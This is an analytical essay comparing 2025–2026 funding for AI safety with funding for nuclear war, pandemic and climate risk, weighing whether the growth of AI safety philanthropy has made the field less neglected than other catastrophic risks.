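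| Risk | Philanthropy | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | About $570 million in 2025; $1.5–1.9 billion expected in 2026 (added up from Manifund) | Over £27 million in one British research fund, part of it private money (Manifund, 2026) | About $50 million a year of donated computing from NVIDIA (Manifund, 2026); in-house safety work not included |
| Nuclear war | About $45 million (Longview Philanthropy, 2026) | About $10 billion, or $1 billion after a discount for poor targeting (80,000 Hours, about 2024) | Not a major source (80,000 Hours, about 2024) |
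| Pandemics | Over $150 million from one foundation by September 2026 (Coefficient Giving) | About $1 billion after a similar discount (80,000 Hours, about 2024) | Not counted |
| Climate change | Not separated | Hundreds of billions of dollars, all payers together (80,000 Hours, about 2024) | Not separated |

Ratios between the figures in the table can mislead because the figures cover different kinds of spending. The AI philanthropy figure counts grants that funders promised during the year, including money for later years. The $10 billion for nuclear war includes a lot of work against terrorism, and the climate figure covers far more than work on extreme warming.

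### AI

AI safety work received about $9 million in total in 2017, according to an estimate cited in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. In 2023, Open Philanthropy alone gave about $46 million, roughly five times as much, according to a figure quoted in Longterm Wiki. That probably made it the largest funder of AI safety in the world.

The foundation, now Coefficient Giving, has rapidly increased its AI giving. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion for the year. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. These totals cover technical safety research, security and field-building. The 2023 figure was counted differently, which may account for some of the growth between 2023 and 2024 but could hardly account for a twentyfold rise in three years.

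Manifund's list shows how much other funders add. It includes policy work as well as technical research and field-building.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate; the foundation was finalising over $130 million of grants in June |
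| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target in hiring material that Longview has since taken down |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | The most it plans to give, across all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | A plan; it had raised over $60 million by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Mostly grants it recommended in September |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 | Mixed |
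| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Philanthropy for AI safety more than tripled in a year if the 2026 figures are right, but they are uncertain. If the OpenAI Foundation grants only the $130 million it was preparing in June, Astralis stops at $60 million, and Longview and Macroscopic only repeat what they gave in 2025, the total is about $1.5 billion, the lower end of the range in the first table.

Some of the money isn't for AI safety work. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, also funds animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers the safety of AI models, but also the effects of AI on young people and defences against biological and cyber attacks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, supports several causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that 86% of the fund's 2025 grant money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity.

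Some money also appears in the list twice. Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has its own row among the smaller funders because it now makes grants too. Manifund thinks such overlaps are too small to matter much overall. More importantly, the list makes support look wider than it is, because a few wealthy donors fund many of its rows. Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz also put $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, and he and Tallinn are both backing Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round.

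There are three figures for Coefficient's spending on AI safety in 2025. Its public database shows $324 million from its AI fund. Manifund reached $409 million by adding $85 million from another fund, which covers global catastrophic risks in general and may include grants that have little to do with AI. Coefficient's own figure is $351 million, which is higher than the database total because the database leaves out some grants. The true amount is probably between $350 million and $410 million. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts Coefficient's giving to all causes at just over $1 billion, so this range is between a third and two fifths of the total.

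#### Three different billions

Three promises of about $1 billion were in circulation in 2026, and people can easily mistake one for another.

Earlier in the year, Coefficient Giving expected its catastrophic-risk division to direct about $1 billion to work that included both AI and biosecurity. Manifund's profile of the foundation describes the sum this way, but its summary table lists all of it under AI. By September, the foundation was forecasting more than $1 billion for AI alone, with biosecurity on top. The table's entry is therefore about right, but the earlier forecast includes biosecurity, which has to be subtracted to get a figure for AI.

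Coefficient also promised $1 billion to GiveWell, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). GiveWell directs donations to health programmes in poor countries, so none of this is for catastrophic risks. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that the foundation was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, and TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* attributes roughly half of that to the GiveWell promise. But the money for GiveWell, AI and biosecurity alone comes to more than $2.1 billion, and Coefficient also funds work on farm animals. Rounding may explain the discrepancy, or some of the promised money may go out in later years.

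The last of the three is the OpenAI Foundation's pledge to grant $1 billion within a year. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, reported that the money would go to health research and to softening the effects of AI on jobs, the economy and mental health. The foundation had granted only $7.6 million in 2024. By late September 2026 it had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes, according to press reports that Manifund cites. By November it had not published a list of its AI resilience grants.

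#### Promised and spent

A grant that a foundation approves this year may cover several years of work. Coefficient's recent awards include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If every grant made in 2026 ran for two years, $1 billion in commitments would add only about $500 million a year to what researchers spend.

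The delay affects S in the break-even test. The field is now spending well below $1.5 billion. But the value of the next dollar depends on the work already expected, and money in a signed grant agreement is very likely to be spent. The committed total is therefore usually the better guide for a donor deciding now, as long as the donor spreads it over the years it covers.

#### Governments and companies

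Government money for AI safety is harder to add up. Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that studies the risks of advanced models, runs a research fund of over £27 million called the Alignment Project. The fund's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several philanthropic funders. None of them has published its share, so it is unclear how much of the total is government money. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer universities awards of about $1.5 million each for a year's work on making AI systems easier to understand and control. These amounts leave out what the government institutes spend on their own staff and testing. More money alone might not strengthen the institutes, since Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that they have had a hard time keeping staff.

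Companies announce their gifts to outside researchers. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA promised $250 million worth of computing over five years, by its own valuation, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, set aside $5 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, started a safety fund of over $10 million in 2023, but Manifund reports that the fund now appears to be winding down.

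These figures omit what AI developers spend on their own safety researchers and the computing those researchers use. If the leading companies together employed 500 such researchers, each costing $1 million a year including computing, they would spend $500 million a year, nearly as much as all philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025. Even an auditor with full access to the accounts would struggle to produce a figure, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a company could classify the same team as safety or product development. The AI row of the table is therefore a minimum, and probably far below the true total.

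### Nuclear war

Private giving on nuclear issues has moved in the opposite direction. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question set for forecasters, reproduces six years of data from the Peace and Security Funding Map, a database of grants:

| Year | Philanthropy on nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
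| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

Total giving fell by two thirds, or more than $56 million, between 2018 and 2021. The MacArthur Foundation's departure, the usual explanation for the field's shortage of money, can account for only a small part of this fall. The foundation's *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls* dates the decision to leave to the end of 2020, and MacArthur then spent a further $30 million before it left. It had been giving about $15 million a year, according to *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022), and its final grants came to about $10 million a year, a cut of $5 million. If the database records a long grant entirely in the year it was awarded, a few large ones could have inflated the peak.

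In Toma's data, MacArthur supplied about $15 million of the field's $47 million a year, or a third, which is less than the "nearly half" in Ord's talk. Toma expected a funding gap of only about $5 million a year after 2023, because Longview was planning to give $10 million.

The loss was more serious for particular organisations, several of which had few other large funders. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group, was receiving $400,000 of its $1.6 million budget from MacArthur. Toma predicted, with very high confidence, that experts would leave the field and might not come back.

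#### Why MacArthur left

MacArthur's stated reason for leaving was that its programme had no clear path to its goals, not that the work was ineffective. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* describes a time-limited "Big Bet" on which the foundation spent $100 million between 2015 and 2020, mainly to end the production of material that can be made into weapons and to eliminate the stockpiles. Outside evaluators reported in 2020 that the groups it funded had contributed workable policy proposals and small reductions in nuclear material, and had helped to keep governments talking to one another. But the evaluators saw no "line-of-sight" to the programme's goals of a stronger and more stable system of nuclear agreements by 2025 and a negotiated deal on weapons material by 2030.

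Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, three members of the programme's staff, gave the same reason in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*. They wrote that they didn't expect to reach such ambitious goals in the time allowed.

Missing a target of that kind is weak evidence about the value of the next dollar. A programme can fall far short of a worldwide treaty on bomb material and still lower the chance of war enough to justify its cost. The evaluation is evidence that $100 million wouldn't transform the field, but it doesn't estimate how much risk each grant removed. The Arms Control Association made a related complaint in *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, asking why the board hadn't moved the money to the parts of its nuclear work where it could see a path to results. The question is fair, although the association had an obvious interest in the answer as a MacArthur grantee.

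#### Since then

Founders Pledge's *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season* put total funding after MacArthur's withdrawal at about $30 million a year, as did 80,000 Hours in its summary. The most recent estimate, from Longview, is about $45 million. Giving may have recovered, or Longview may count more kinds of work. Longview thinks less than half of the money goes to the work most relevant to catastrophic risk, which leaves at most about $22 million a year for preventing the largest wars.

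Some of the remaining funders have started to pool their money. In *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (2025), Carnegie Corporation of New York announced a joint fund of up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million over two years from Carnegie, by then the largest private funder in the field. The first round drew nearly 500 applications, and in January 2026 Carnegie named 12 winners, who shared $5.44 million (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 2026). According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the proposals the funders considered promising totalled over $68 million, so the funders could pay for about 8% of them by value. By comparison, Coefficient Giving granted $160 million to Resolution, a new AI alignment research organisation, which is more than three times a year's philanthropy for the entire nuclear field.

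### Pandemics and climate change

Coefficient Giving again has the clearest funding data for pandemics. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million for 2026 by September. That is more than three times all private giving on nuclear war. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 7% adds only about $2.4 million for 2025. Part of the OpenAI Foundation's money will also go to biological defences.

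The government figure is much weaker. 80,000 Hours mentions it only in passing, saying that its $1 billion figure for nuclear risk is close to its guess for pandemic prevention. Both numbers include a heavy discount for spending that does little against the worst cases. Ordinary public health budgets are vastly larger, and some of that money, such as funding for disease surveillance, would also help in an extreme pandemic. The table leaves out company spending for a similar reason. Drug firms spend heavily on vaccines, but mostly for diseases that already have paying customers.

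Climate change receives far more, at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The $8 billion of direct US government spending mentioned earlier is a small part of this. Much of the money buys wind farms, electric cars and other things that people would partly have wanted anyway. It is still more relevant to catastrophic warming than most nuclear spending is to nuclear war, because the same gases cause moderate and extreme warming, and each ton of carbon dioxide kept out of the air reduces the chance of both. Guarding a store of uranium against thieves, by contrast, does little to prevent a war between Russia and the United States.

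### Which money counts?

Private donors give tens of millions of dollars a year to reduce nuclear risk, while governments spend billions. Advocates of nuclear philanthropy usually quote the private figure, and sceptics quote the government one.

Sceptics argue that MacArthur's exit, though sad for the people who lost their grants, hardly affects anyone else's choice of cause, because philanthropy is such a small share of total spending. An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours profile put all relevant spending at $1–10 billion a year. If we take $4 billion as a central value, the $47 million a year that philanthropy averaged before MacArthur left is about 1.2% of the total. If every private donor had left, S would have fallen by about 1%, and with logarithmic returns the value of the next dollar would have risen by about 1%. Losing MacArthur's $15 million alone would have made a difference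 of 0.4%.

If we count only philanthropy, the same exit cut S from $47 million to $32 million and made the next dollar almost 50% more valuable. The two ways of counting differ by much more than any plausible error in the sums. Dividing by $45 million instead of $10 billion makes nuclear work look more than 200 times as neglected.

The usual reply to the sceptics is that most government money is spent for purposes other than preventing nuclear war. The budgets listed by 80,000 Hours support this. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has about $25 billion a year, but $19.8 billion goes to modernising weapons and only about $2.5 billion to non-proliferation, emergency response and counter-terrorism. The State Department's arms control bureau had about $8 million. The organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests has about $125 million, and the International Atomic Energy Agency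 spends around €200 million on safety, security and verification, much of it related to power stations. 80,000 Hours guessed from such figures that governments spend about $10 billion on reducing nuclear risk. It then lowered its estimate to $1 billion, because most of the effort goes into keeping weapons from terrorists and new states and little into preventing a large war.

Longview's narrower count puts US civilian spending on arms control, safeguards and threat reduction at about $2.3 billion a year, while the country plans to spend about $946 billion on its nuclear forces over a decade.

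The $946 billion doesn't belong in a total for safety spending, because supporters of the weapons say they deter attack and critics say they make war more likely. Such spending can change the size of the risk, but it doesn't show that the best ways to reduce the risk have already been funded. Including it would be the same mistake as counting the cost of building more powerful AI as spending on AI safety.

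Non-proliferation is a harder case. More nuclear states mean more ways for a war to start, and stolen uranium could end up in a bomb, so the sceptics are right that this spending lowers the danger to some extent. They can also object that when 80,000 Hours cuts $10 billion to $1 billion because the money is badly targeted, it is already judging cost-effectiveness, which the budget was supposed to help estimate. An analyst who discounts spending whenever it seems ineffective can make almost any cause look neglected.

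S is in the formula to represent how many of the good opportunities other people have already taken. It should therefore include only money that competes for the same opportunities as the donor's next dollar, regardless of who spends it or how well they choose. Guards at a uranium store don't use up opportunities for private talks between American and Chinese experts, so their wages shouldn't count towards S for a donor who wants to fund such talks. Spending on a government programme of similar talks should count in full, even if the programme is run badly.

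Government budgets can make private money more valuable, because donors can influence how a large public budget is spent. Longview's main example is the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Cold War. Philanthropists had supported the early work that turned a vague fear of loose warheads into a policy proposal. But the programme is a famous success, and nobody has a list of the proposals that donors funded and governments ignored, so the example doesn't show how often such funding works.

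If a donor counts only the roughly $22 million spent on preventing the largest wars, r must also be limited to the part of nuclear risk that research, talks and training can reduce. That part may be small if a few presidents and generals make the decisive choices.

The same rule has to apply to AI, and comparisons most often go wrong here. The 80,000 Hours profile compares about $30 million of nuclear philanthropy with "at least $50 million" for AI, but the AI figure is now about thirty times higher. AI safety receives between 33 and 41 times as much philanthropy as nuclear risk. If government money counts for nuclear war, then government institutes and the companies' own safety teams must count for AI. On that basis, nuclear risk may still receive more, because $10 billion is several times the known total for AI. If the discounted $1 billion is used instead, AI receives more from philanthropy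 alone. Which risk looks more neglected therefore depends on how spending is counted, and counting all government spending for one risk but only private gifts for the other determines the answer in advance.

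## Has the new money ended the case that AI safety is neglected?

People used to recommend AI safety work partly because the danger was enormous and partly because almost nobody was working on it. The field's largest funder still chooses its causes in this way. Coefficient Giving's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* (2025) lists both importance and neglect among the things it looks for. Critics accept that the danger is enormous, but they think the field now has too much money for the old recommendation to stand. Their argument runs like this:

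1. Donors favoured AI safety partly because it had hardly any money.
2. It now has a great deal.
3. Each extra dollar in a field achieves less than the one before.
4. The next dollar may therefore do more good against some other risk.

AI safety work received about $9 million in 2017. In 2026, philanthropists alone are likely to commit $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion, roughly 170 to 200 times as much. If returns are logarithmic, and the size and tractability of the risk haven't changed, an extra dollar now does roughly 1/170 to 1/200 as much good as it would have done in 2017.

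The extra work should also have reduced the risk, but this matters much less. An increase from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year is about seven and a half doublings. If each doubling removed 2% of a 10% risk, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen to about 8.5%, which lowers the value of the next dollar by only 15%.

Even if a dollar spent on AI safety now does a 200th of the good it once did, it can still be the best use of money if it originally did more than 200 times as much good as a dollar spent on any other risk. So the critics' argument also depends on how large AI's original lead was and how the budgets for other risks have changed.

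### Who makes the argument

Hardly anyone has published the argument in full. The closest versions apply it to workers instead of dollars, or to only one part of the field.

In October 2025, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, put the chance of an existential catastrophe at roughly 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology (*Ajeya's Quick takes*, 2025). Cotra still bet that a number of generalists, people good at operations, analysis or writing, should leave AI safety and policy for biosecurity. Biosecurity seemed "a lot more neglected right now" and had plenty of straightforward work that could greatly reduce the risk, such as detecting pathogens and stockpiling protective equipment. Cotra thought such work was much harder to find in AI, especially outside technical research.

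Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, asked whether the 1–3% included biological catastrophes that AI helps to cause. Cotra, who had largely taken the figure from a colleague in biosecurity, guessed that it covered people using AI to make weapons but not a misaligned AI using a pathogen to seize power. Pandemic defences would help in that case too, so the comparison is a little unfair to biosecurity. Lifland also objected that comparing chances of catastrophe leaves out the value of shaping what AI does for the world if things go well. Cotra agreed that people suited to that work had a stronger reason to stay. But most generalists in the field were working on AI takeover and ordinary misuse, which Cotra thought could fairly be compared with pandemics.

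The philosopher David Thorstad doubted the biological figure, saying there was little evidence for an existential risk of that kind. Cotra's colleague replied with the example of mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. But one example doesn't establish a probability, and Cotra's advice depends on the 1–3% estimate being roughly right. If the true figure were 0.1%, AI would be about 250 times as large a risk, and biosecurity would have to be extraordinarily tractable or extraordinarily short of workers to make up the difference.

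Tyler John gives similar advice in *AIxBio looks pretty bad*. John agrees that misaligned AI is the more compelling case of an existential risk, but thinks too many people have moved into AI. In John's view, the next three to five capable, undecided generalists "should go into bio rather than AI". Work on AI requires skills that are more specialised, such as machine learning and diplomacy. John also suspects that people chose AI partly because it is good for their careers and has higher status. If so, the shortage of people in biosecurity is better evidence that good opportunities remain there, because it is partly due to those incentives rather than a lack of useful work.

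But John also reports that biosecurity had a clear plan and available funding, and lacked people who could run a large project on their own. That shortage is a good reason for people to move into biosecurity, but a weak reason to move money there.

A comment by Zach Stein-Perlman, who researches priorities for donors concerned with the long-term future, suggests that returns in AI safety have fallen very steeply. He estimates that a year of work by the AI safety nonprofits is worth about 50 billion times as much as one marginal dollar. Since philanthropists are giving $1.5–1.9 billion this year, the average dollar would do roughly 26 to 33 times as much good as the next one. If returns had followed a logarithmic curve starting from the $9 million of 2017, the average dollar would do only about five times as much good as the next. Some of the gap may exist because people in these nonprofits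 accept much less pay than their work is worth. The estimate is also a rough personal judgement, which Stein-Perlman used to value researchers, not to argue that donors should leave. By that estimate, a researcher who contributes 1/5,000 of the field's value would be worth $10 million a year, which again implies that good people are scarcer than money.

### The break-even test on 2026 budgets

The table applies the break-even test to 2026 spending figures, using Ord's estimates of risk size and assuming equal tractability. Under these assumptions, the next dollar is better spent on AI than on another risk if AI exceeds that risk by a larger factor in size than in budget.

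| AI compared with | Money counted | AI's lead in size | AI's budget ÷ the other budget | The next dollar does more good on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Philanthropy only | 100 | 33–41 | AI, by 2.4–3 times |
| Nuclear war | Philanthropy and $1 billion from governments | 100 | 1.4–1.8 | AI, by 56–70 times |
| Nuclear war | Philanthropy and $10 billion from governments | 100 | 0.15–0.18 | AI, by 540–670 times |
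| Pandemics | Philanthropy only | 3 | 10–12 | Pandemics, by 3.3–4.1 times |
| Pandemics | Philanthropy and $1 billion from governments | 3 | 1.3–1.6 | AI, by 1.9–2.3 times |

The AI budget in every row includes only philanthropy, because nobody knows what governments and companies spend on AI safety. The rows that include government money for the other risk therefore overstate how neglected AI safety is by comparison.

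#### Nuclear war

In 2017 private donors gave $73 million for nuclear issues, eight times what AI safety received. By the same calculation, the next dollar for AI safety that year was about 800 times as valuable as the next dollar for nuclear work. Counting only philanthropy, that ratio has since fallen to about three, because funding for AI safety has grown and funding for nuclear work has shrunk.

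A threefold lead is too small to rely on. It disappears if doubling the nuclear budget would remove 6% of the nuclear risk and doubling the AI budget only 2% of the AI risk. Ord's nuclear estimate could also easily be wrong by more than a factor of three, as an exchange under Todd's (2024) post *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* shows. Todd had mentioned that philanthropists were giving nuclear security perhaps $30 million in total. A reader asked why Open Philanthropy didn't double that, since the cost would be a tiny share of its budget, and argued that people underestimate how badly a nuclear war could damage humanity's prospects without killing everyone.

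Ord replied that he had assumed civilisation was about ten times as likely to collapse as humanity was to die out directly, with a 90% chance of recovery from a collapse. Counting collapse had therefore roughly doubled his estimate. He had not counted the other catastrophes that a nuclear stand-off could make more likely, which would raise the figure further. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, put the yearly chance of extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion, some 843,000 times lower than the figure he inferred from Ord's reply. If Grilo is right, reducing nuclear risk could not be the better use of money for someone who cares only about extinction, however budgets are counted.

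Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, guessed that AI and the worst pandemics were still more pressing than nuclear security. But he noted that an understaffed foundation has a reason to skip small grants in a field it doesn't already cover, and he suggested that nuclear work would suit medium-sized donors well.

With government money included, the next dollar does at least 56 times as much good on AI as on nuclear risk. But most government money doesn't fund the kind of talks and policy research that philanthropists pay for, so the philanthropic row is more relevant to a donor considering that work. If such work could affect only a third of the nuclear risk, the next dollar would do seven to nine times as much good on AI, instead of about three times. Philanthropists can also affect less of the AI risk to the extent that companies they can't influence through nonprofits make the decisive choices.

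#### Pandemics

The critics' case is strongest when AI is compared with pandemics. AI has ten times the philanthropic budget but, on Ord's figures, only three times the risk. The pandemic budget in the table is incomplete, since it covers only one foundation up to September. But even if the true figure were $250 million, the next dollar would do about twice as much good on pandemics as on AI. It would do equal good on either if philanthropists gave between $500 million and $620 million a year to work on pandemics.

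Counting a billion dollars of government spending on pandemics reverses the result, and counting the missing government and company spending on AI safety could reverse it again. If that AI safety spending exceeds about $2 billion a year, the comparison favors pandemics even when all spending is counted. That is a lot of money for in-house safety teams, though not an absurd amount.

Cotra's estimates lead to a different answer from Ord's. In the middle of each range, AI is 12.5 times as large a risk as biology, and its philanthropic budget is larger by almost exactly the same factor. The choice then depends on tractability, where Cotra thought biosecurity had the advantage. At the ends of the ranges, AI could be anywhere from half to three times as good a buy as biosecurity.

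### Money for building more powerful AI

Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on making AI more powerful, far more than is spent on making it safe. This gap doesn't measure how neglected AI safety is, because buying chips to train a larger model doesn't use up any of the good ideas for making models safe. Defenders often cite the gap as obvious proof that safety is still neglected.

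The money can increase the risk by making dangerous AI more likely or bringing it sooner. If Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 was too low because investment has grown faster than he expected, a donor should raise that estimate. Raising it to 1 in 5 would double the value of the next dollar. But a donor whose risk estimate already accounts for the investment can't count it again as evidence of neglect.

Spending on more powerful AI may even increase spending on safety. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* describes a simplified model in which companies have commercial reasons to pay for safety, because an AI that causes harm can damage their brand or bring lawsuits and regulation. They fund safety until another dollar spent on it earns them no more than another dollar spent on the AI's abilities. In this model, companies would do the commercially useful safety work anyway, so anyone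 else who does it adds roughly nothing. A donor judging how neglected that work is would therefore have to include company budgets, which make it very crowded. Those budgets are irrelevant to safety work that no company would profit from, which may have hardly any funding.

Political campaigns are an exception, because opposing groups spend directly against each other. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group backing congressional candidates who favour safety rules. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that a rival group, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million on candidates who want lighter regulation.

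The safety side's next dollar can be less useful when its opponent is much richer. Suppose, crudely, that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the money. If both sides had $20 million, another million would raise the safety side's chance from 50% to 51.2%. If the other side had $125 million instead, the same million would raise it from 13.8% to 14.4%, which is half as much.

### Yearly and cumulative spending

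Another reply is that cumulative spending matters more than the annual budget, and that AI safety is a young field.

Comparing cumulative rather than annual spending strengthens the case for working on AI over nuclear war. If annual giving to AI safety grew at a steady rate from $9 million in 2017 to $566 million in 2025, the total by the end of 2026 will be about $3 billion, with more than half given in 2026. Philanthropists have funded nuclear work since the Cold War, and $45 million a year for forty years would come to $1.8 billion. AI's cumulative budget would therefore be less than twice the nuclear one, although its annual budget is 33 to 41 times as large. On Ord's risk estimates, the next dollar would do 55 to 60 times as much good on AI as on nuclear war.

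That calculation gives a grant from 1986 the same weight as one from last year. Some old work lasts, but experts retire, treaties lapse, and a new arms race would create problems that nobody has worked on yet. If past work loses a tenth of its value each year, the nuclear total shrinks to about $440 million, while the AI total shrinks only to $2.6–2.9 billion because so much of the AI spending is recent. AI's lead then falls to a factor of about 16, which weakens the reply but doesn't refute it.

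Counting several years of spending instead of one does little to strengthen the case for AI over pandemics, because philanthropic money for pandemics is also recent. Coefficient Giving committed about $1.5 billion to AI from 2024 to 2026 and about $245 million to biosecurity. That is about six times as much for AI, compared with nearly seven times in 2026 alone. If AI risk is only three times as large as pandemic risk, the next dollar still does more good on pandemics. To argue otherwise, defenders of AI funding would have to count decades of government work on pandemics as well, and then explain why that work used up opportunities donors would otherwise have now.

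Totals of past giving also leave out money that hasn't arrived yet, which counts if people will spend it before the danger comes. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported in March 2026 that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the company's February valuation, the pledges were worth about $37.8 billion, more than twelve times everything philanthropists have given to AI safety so far. Nobody can force the founders to pay, and some of the money may go to political campaigns or malaria nets. But if even a tenth of the pledged money reached AI safety work in time, it would exceed all past philanthropic giving to the field.

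Some donors draw the opposite conclusion from the expected windfall. According to Transformer, Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project, reasons that if a charity will receive a lot of money next year, a dollar is worth more to it now. This is correct if early money does something that later money can't, such as training staff who can then spend the windfall well. But if a dollar now and a dollar next year would pay for the same research, the coming billions lower the value of both.

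### Have good projects kept pace with the money?

A field's budget can grow without lowering the value of the next dollar if its supply of good projects grows as fast. In 2024, after more than 25 conversations, mostly with senior managers and researchers, Todd reported that opportunities to fund AI safety had increased dramatically while donors had less money than before. The bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 had removed one of the field's main funders. To him, the next dollar therefore seemed more valuable than it had a few years earlier.

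The reasoning was sound, but half of it is out of date because donors now have much more money. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI have grown about sixfold since 2024. For the next dollar to do as much good as it did then, doubling the budget would now have to remove six times as large a share of the risk. If doubling it removed 2% of the risk in 2024, it would have to remove 12% today. The field now has better systems to test ideas on and more organisations able to hire, but a sixfold improvement in two years would be remarkable.

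By October 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, expected billions of dollars in new donations. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill 2025), he worried less about a shortage of money than about whether people would know how best to use it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) Very large grants don't settle the matter either way. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution shows that a foundation can find somewhere to put that much money, but not that the last million did as much good as the first.

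Todd also thought in 2024 that the field was distributing its resources more efficiently, which made especially neglected causes or projects harder to find. This weakens the critics' case too, because efficient funders would leave only small differences between AI and other risks in the value of the next dollar. Donors have reason to doubt any calculation that finds a huge difference.

### Less time to act

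AI has advanced much faster than most people expected, and people who still consider AI safety neglected argue that this makes funding more urgent. If dangerous systems arrive sooner, less safety work will have been done by then, and each dollar will be a larger share of the total spent.

The effect is real, but the annual budget has grown faster than the expected time left has shrunk. Suppose that in 2025 a donor expected ten more years of work at that year's budget of about $570 million, or $5.7 billion in all. If the donor now expects only five years at $1.5–1.9 billion a year, the total is $7.5–9.5 billion, so the field is still more crowded than before. To cancel out one year's growth in funding, the time left would have to fall from ten years to between three and four.

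Less time also changes which work is worth funding. Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in 2025, thinks that much current AI safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away. But he cites forecasts of a 25–75% chance that it arrives within five to ten years. A campaign that waited for 10 or 20 years of policy research and expert agreement would probably start too late, though that approach might otherwise be ideal. So a donor who expects transformative AI soon has a reason to fund different work, and only a weak reason to add money to research that needs decades.

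### Neglect inside the field

Some people accept that AI safety as a whole has plenty of money but say that particular parts of it are still neglected. On this view, a donor can stay with the largest risk and still find a good use for the next dollar, as long as it goes to one of those parts.

#### Policy advocacy

Dickens thinks the funding gap is in policy advocacy. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) calls AI misalignment the biggest existential risk and reviews 77 organisations. By its quick estimates, turning safety ideas into law and practice gets less than a tenth as much money as research. The difference is smaller in numbers of people. Jason Green-Lowe, a former head of an AI policy group, estimated from LinkedIn data that governance researchers outnumber governance advocates by three to one.

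The break-even test is simpler here because both kinds of work address the same risk, so its size doesn't affect the comparison. If advocacy has a tenth of research's budget, the next dollar does more good in advocacy as long as doubling that budget would remove more than a tenth as much risk as doubling research's would. Advocacy seems likely to pass this test easily, because research on how to make AI safe reduces the risk only if companies use it. Dickens points out that companies and governments often adopt such ideas only after somebody has drafted a rule and argued for it.

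But more money for advocacy could do harm, because advocacy can backfire. Dickens knows people he respects who think it does so by default, though he doesn't understand why. He believes that much past advocacy did backfire, because telling people how important AI would be encouraged them to build it. But his own research found that peaceful protests tend to raise public support, and he thinks milder kinds of advocacy are unlikely to do worse. He was also encouraged that SB 1047, a California safety bill, passed the legislature, although the governor vetoed it. Dickens spent three months on the whole review and has no background in policy. He made no serious attempt to measure the two budgets, so his factor of ten is mostly an impression.

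Political money has also grown since he wrote. If advocacy received less than a tenth as much as research in 2025, it had at most about $50 million, and Anthropic's gift to Public First was well over a third of that. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects far more to follow as employees of AI companies sell their shares. In *The Flood*, he warns that only a handful of safety groups in Washington are ready to receive it and that most of them follow the same strategy.

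Leicht thinks people who want to concentrate money on that strategy overrate "the marginal returns on political spending". The first money persuades some politicians to take up the cause, but after that, more money mostly pays for expensive election fights. His example is a 2026 Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who had championed AI safety, lost despite about $19 million of spending on his side, while the rival group paid to defeat him. One race is weak evidence, especially as the winner had been the favourite from the start. But it fits Leicht's larger worry that money from a few easily recognised groups leads opponents to spend as well and other politicians to avoid the subject.

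This is the critics' argument applied to one part of the field, but Leicht still wants donors to fund work on AI. He wants them to pay for new, independent organisations that can talk to politicians of all political views, and to start before the large sums arrive, because a reputation in Washington takes time to build.

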